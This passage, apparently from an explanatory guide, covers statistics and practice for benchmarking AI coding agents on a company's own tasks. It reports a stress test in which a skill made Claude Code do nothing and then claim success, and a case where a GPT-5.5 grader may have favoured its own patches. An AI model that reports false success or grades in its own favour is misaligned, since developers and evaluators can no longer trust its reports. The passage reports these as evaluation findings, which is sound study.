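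| True difference | Agents disagree on 15% of tasks | Agents disagree on 30% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,300 tasks | 2,600 tasks |
| 6 points | 325 tasks | 650 tasks |
| 10 points | 115 tasks | 235 tasks |
| 20 points | Impossible | 57 tasks |

The last row has a gap because two agents can't differ by 20 points if they disagree on only 15% of the tasks. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks.

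A pilot run gives an estimate of q, the share of tasks on which the two agents disagree. Fullscript's two harnesses disagreed on 17% of tasks. The confidence intervals for Shahidi and colleagues' two comparisons imply disagreement on about 19% and 23%. If q is 20%, detecting a 6-point difference takes about 430 tasks.

Meta had enough tasks for this because it combined suites from five groups of teams. Across all 552 tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 65.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 60.5%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But in the smallest group, with 42 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored higher. It alone solved three of those tasks, and GPT-5.5 alone solved one. A team with only those 42 tasks might have chosen the weaker model.

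Repeated runs can partly make up for a shortage of tasks. Suppose half of the variation in the 6-point example comes from randomness between runs. Running every task three times would then reduce the number of tasks needed from 325 to about 215, but each agent would need 645 runs instead of 325. Adding new tasks is better if the team can make them easily. In-house tasks usually take much more effort to prepare than to run, so repeating them is often worthwhile.

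Microsoft suggests starting with five to ten tasks. That is enough to find problems with the set-up, but not to rank agents that are at all close. With five tasks, even the largest possible difference between two agents has a p-value of 0.06. Fullscript got this result on its code-review tasks, where Sonnet solved all five and Qwen solved none.

### What thirty tasks can still show

Thirty tasks are enough to detect a very large difference between two agents. If the agents get different results on nine of the tasks, one has to win eight of those nine, a lead of 23 points, for the difference to be detectable. Shahidi and colleagues used a suite of 40 tasks to test two skills for Claude Code, one that made the agent narrate in Early Modern English and one that made it do nothing and then claim success. The first lowered the pass rate from 76% to 66%, which could easily be chance. The second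 lowered it to zero. A small suite is therefore a good way to catch a disastrous new version or a broken configuration.

Differences in cost are often easier to measure than differences in quality. If the ratio of two agents' costs typically varies by a factor of two from task to task, the average ratio over 30 tasks is uncertain by about 13%, so a cost difference of 30% or more would usually be clear. Vals AI, an evaluation company, tested models on 46 tasks from one of its private repositories. GPT-5.6 Luna solved one task fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol but cost $0.35 per task, compared with $1.44 for Sol. GPT-5.6 Terra also solved one fewer than Sol and took 215 seconds, compared with 554 for Sol. A one-task difference is too small to justify preferring Sol, but the differences in cost and time are large enough to act on.

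A small suite also reveals common kinds of failure. If a certain mistake happens on one task in ten, the chance of seeing it at least once in 30 tasks is about 96%. InstaLILY's engineers read the runs for 22 tasks that failed on every attempt. In 11 of them, the agent's logic was right but it got a detail wrong, such as making up a new name for a field that already had one. In four, the agent put the change in the wrong place or changed too much. Only six seemed too hard for the agent. A team that finds a pattern like this can change its instructions or harness, which may help more than switching models.

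### How a home-made benchmark goes wrong

A suite can end up unrepresentative of the real workload because good tests are easier to find for some kinds of change than for others. Jha and colleagues narrowed tens of thousands of changes to 132 tasks. A team can detect this problem by comparing the changes it sampled with the tasks it kept. If interface work is 30% of the sample but 5% of the suite, the results are weak evidence about interface work. Separate results for each kind of task would show whether this affects the ranking.

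Tasks also go stale. Some of Meta's compilers and other tools expire after 30 to 365 days, and its code search covers only the current version of the code. Jha and colleagues therefore undo each change in today's code instead of going back to an old copy. As the code evolves, fewer of the old changes can be undone cleanly, so they have to keep replacing tasks. Rerunning every reference patch before each round is an easy way to find stale tasks, because a patch that used to pass will now fail. Whenever the tasks change, the current agent also needs a new run, since its old score no longer applies.

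If a test depends on one particular implementation, every agent may fail the task, including some whose patches look fine to an engineer. Experts at Meta checked 58 verdicts from Benchmark Factory's grader and judged five to be wrong. In all five, the grader had rejected a patch for lacking details that weren't in the task description.

Making prompts more precise fixes that problem but can create another, because real requests are often vague. Many prompts in Meta's suite use internal terms without explaining them, or ask the agent to copy an existing pattern that it first has to find. If the suite's prompts are much longer than the requests in the team's logs, or the agents do much better on the suite than in daily work, the prompts are probably too clear. The team can run some tasks with both a precise and a vague prompt to see whether the same agent wins.

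Tuning the harness on the test tasks is perhaps the easiest mistake to make. InstaLILY used an AI model to read its agent's failures on 14 tasks and suggest changes to the prompt. One suggestion, a checklist, raised the average score by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in a fresh set of runs the score was 0.01 below the original. InstaLILY had found that an unchanged agent's score on those tasks normally varied by up to about 0.11. Setting some tasks aside until the tuning is finished guards against this mistake, and InstaLILY reserved one whole code base. The reserved tasks stop being an independent check once anyone uses the failures on them to make another change.

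Benchmark Factory carries a different risk. It accepts a suite only if models expected to be better, based on their release order and public results, pass more of its tasks. This is a reasonable check for broken graders, but a suite that has to agree with the public ranking of those models can't be independent evidence that the ranking holds on the company's code. A team that wants to test the public ranking can avoid this problem by using only an obvious pair for the check, such as its best candidate and a much older, smaller model, and leaving out the other candidates.

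### Cost, outside checks and the evidence

The most practical objection to testing agents on your own tasks is that it takes too much work. Running three agents three times on each of 60 tasks makes 540 runs, which would cost about $1,080 at $2 per run. Engineers' time would probably cost much more. If each task takes two hours to prepare at $100 an hour, the total rises to about $13,000. Databricks found a difference of 66 cents per task between two models of similar quality. Saving that much per task would cover the cost of the test after about 20,000 tasks. Thirty developers who each delegate ten tasks a day would need about three months to get there, and by then the team might want to test newer models. With 300 developers, it would take about a week.

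Preparing the tasks is getting easier. Benchmark Factory can test four models on about 120 tasks within a few hours, and it built one of its five accepted suites in two such rounds. Vals AI's *Turn Your GitHub Repository into A Custom Benchmark* describes a service that finds suitable merged changes, writes the prompts and checks that the hidden tests fail before the fix and pass after it. A company has to give the service access to its code, and its own engineers should still read a sample of the tasks, since six of the 30 tasks in Meta's expert review were of poor quality.

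A small team may never have the 300 or more tasks it would need to separate agents that perform similarly. It can combine tasks with other teams in the company, as Meta did, or accept that it can't tell which agent is better and choose the cheaper one. It can also check public benchmarks. If an agent leads by a few tasks on the team's own set and by a clear margin on several public suites, the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone.

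Live trials don't require the team to build tasks. The team assigns each real request to one of two agents at random, and records which patches it merges and how long they take to review. Of these methods, only live trials can measure developers' time directly. But the two agents work on different requests, so differences in difficulty no longer cancel out. If about 65% of requests succeed, detecting a 6-point difference takes about 1,000 requests for each agent, compared with 325 tasks in the paired test. Jha and colleagues warn that live trials take weeks and can give some developers a worse tool during that time. A company can avoid the second problem by running the new agent on real requests without showing anyone its output, but such runs are hard to reproduce.

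Another objection is that nobody outside the company can check the result. The few people who choose the tasks and repair the tests may also have a favourite agent. It helps to fix the threshold in advance, review patches blind, and have another team look through the tasks before anyone sees the scores. A shared private suite goes further, because an outside organisation holds the tasks and runs every agent. According to *About Vals*, Vals AI scores models on test sets that it keeps private so that nobody can train on them. But the tasks in a shared suite will be less like any one team's work, so it is better to use the suite to check a home-made benchmark than to replace it.

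There is also little published evidence that a company's own test leads to a better choice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, which reviews research and practitioners' reports up to early August 2026, calls the evidence for this practice "the thinnest in the chapter". It found only two sources. The first, by Jha and colleagues, shows that a company can build such a suite but not that the results apply anywhere else. The second is a practitioner's account of a model that ranked near the 90th percentile on a test of general reasoning but failed basic mortgage-underwriting tasks.

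Shahidi and colleagues have since added some support. Their suites ranked GPT-5.5 above GPT-5.4, although the team had tested only Claude models while building the suites. However, GPT-5.5 was also the grader and may have favoured its own patches. A buyer could also have guessed the ranking without any test, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after GPT-5.4. A more convincing study would follow companies whose own tests disagreed with the public ranking and check which better predicted how the agents performed afterwards, but nobody seems to have published one. A company can collect this evidence by sending a small random share of its requests to the runner-up and comparing the two agents' merge rates and review times after a few months.
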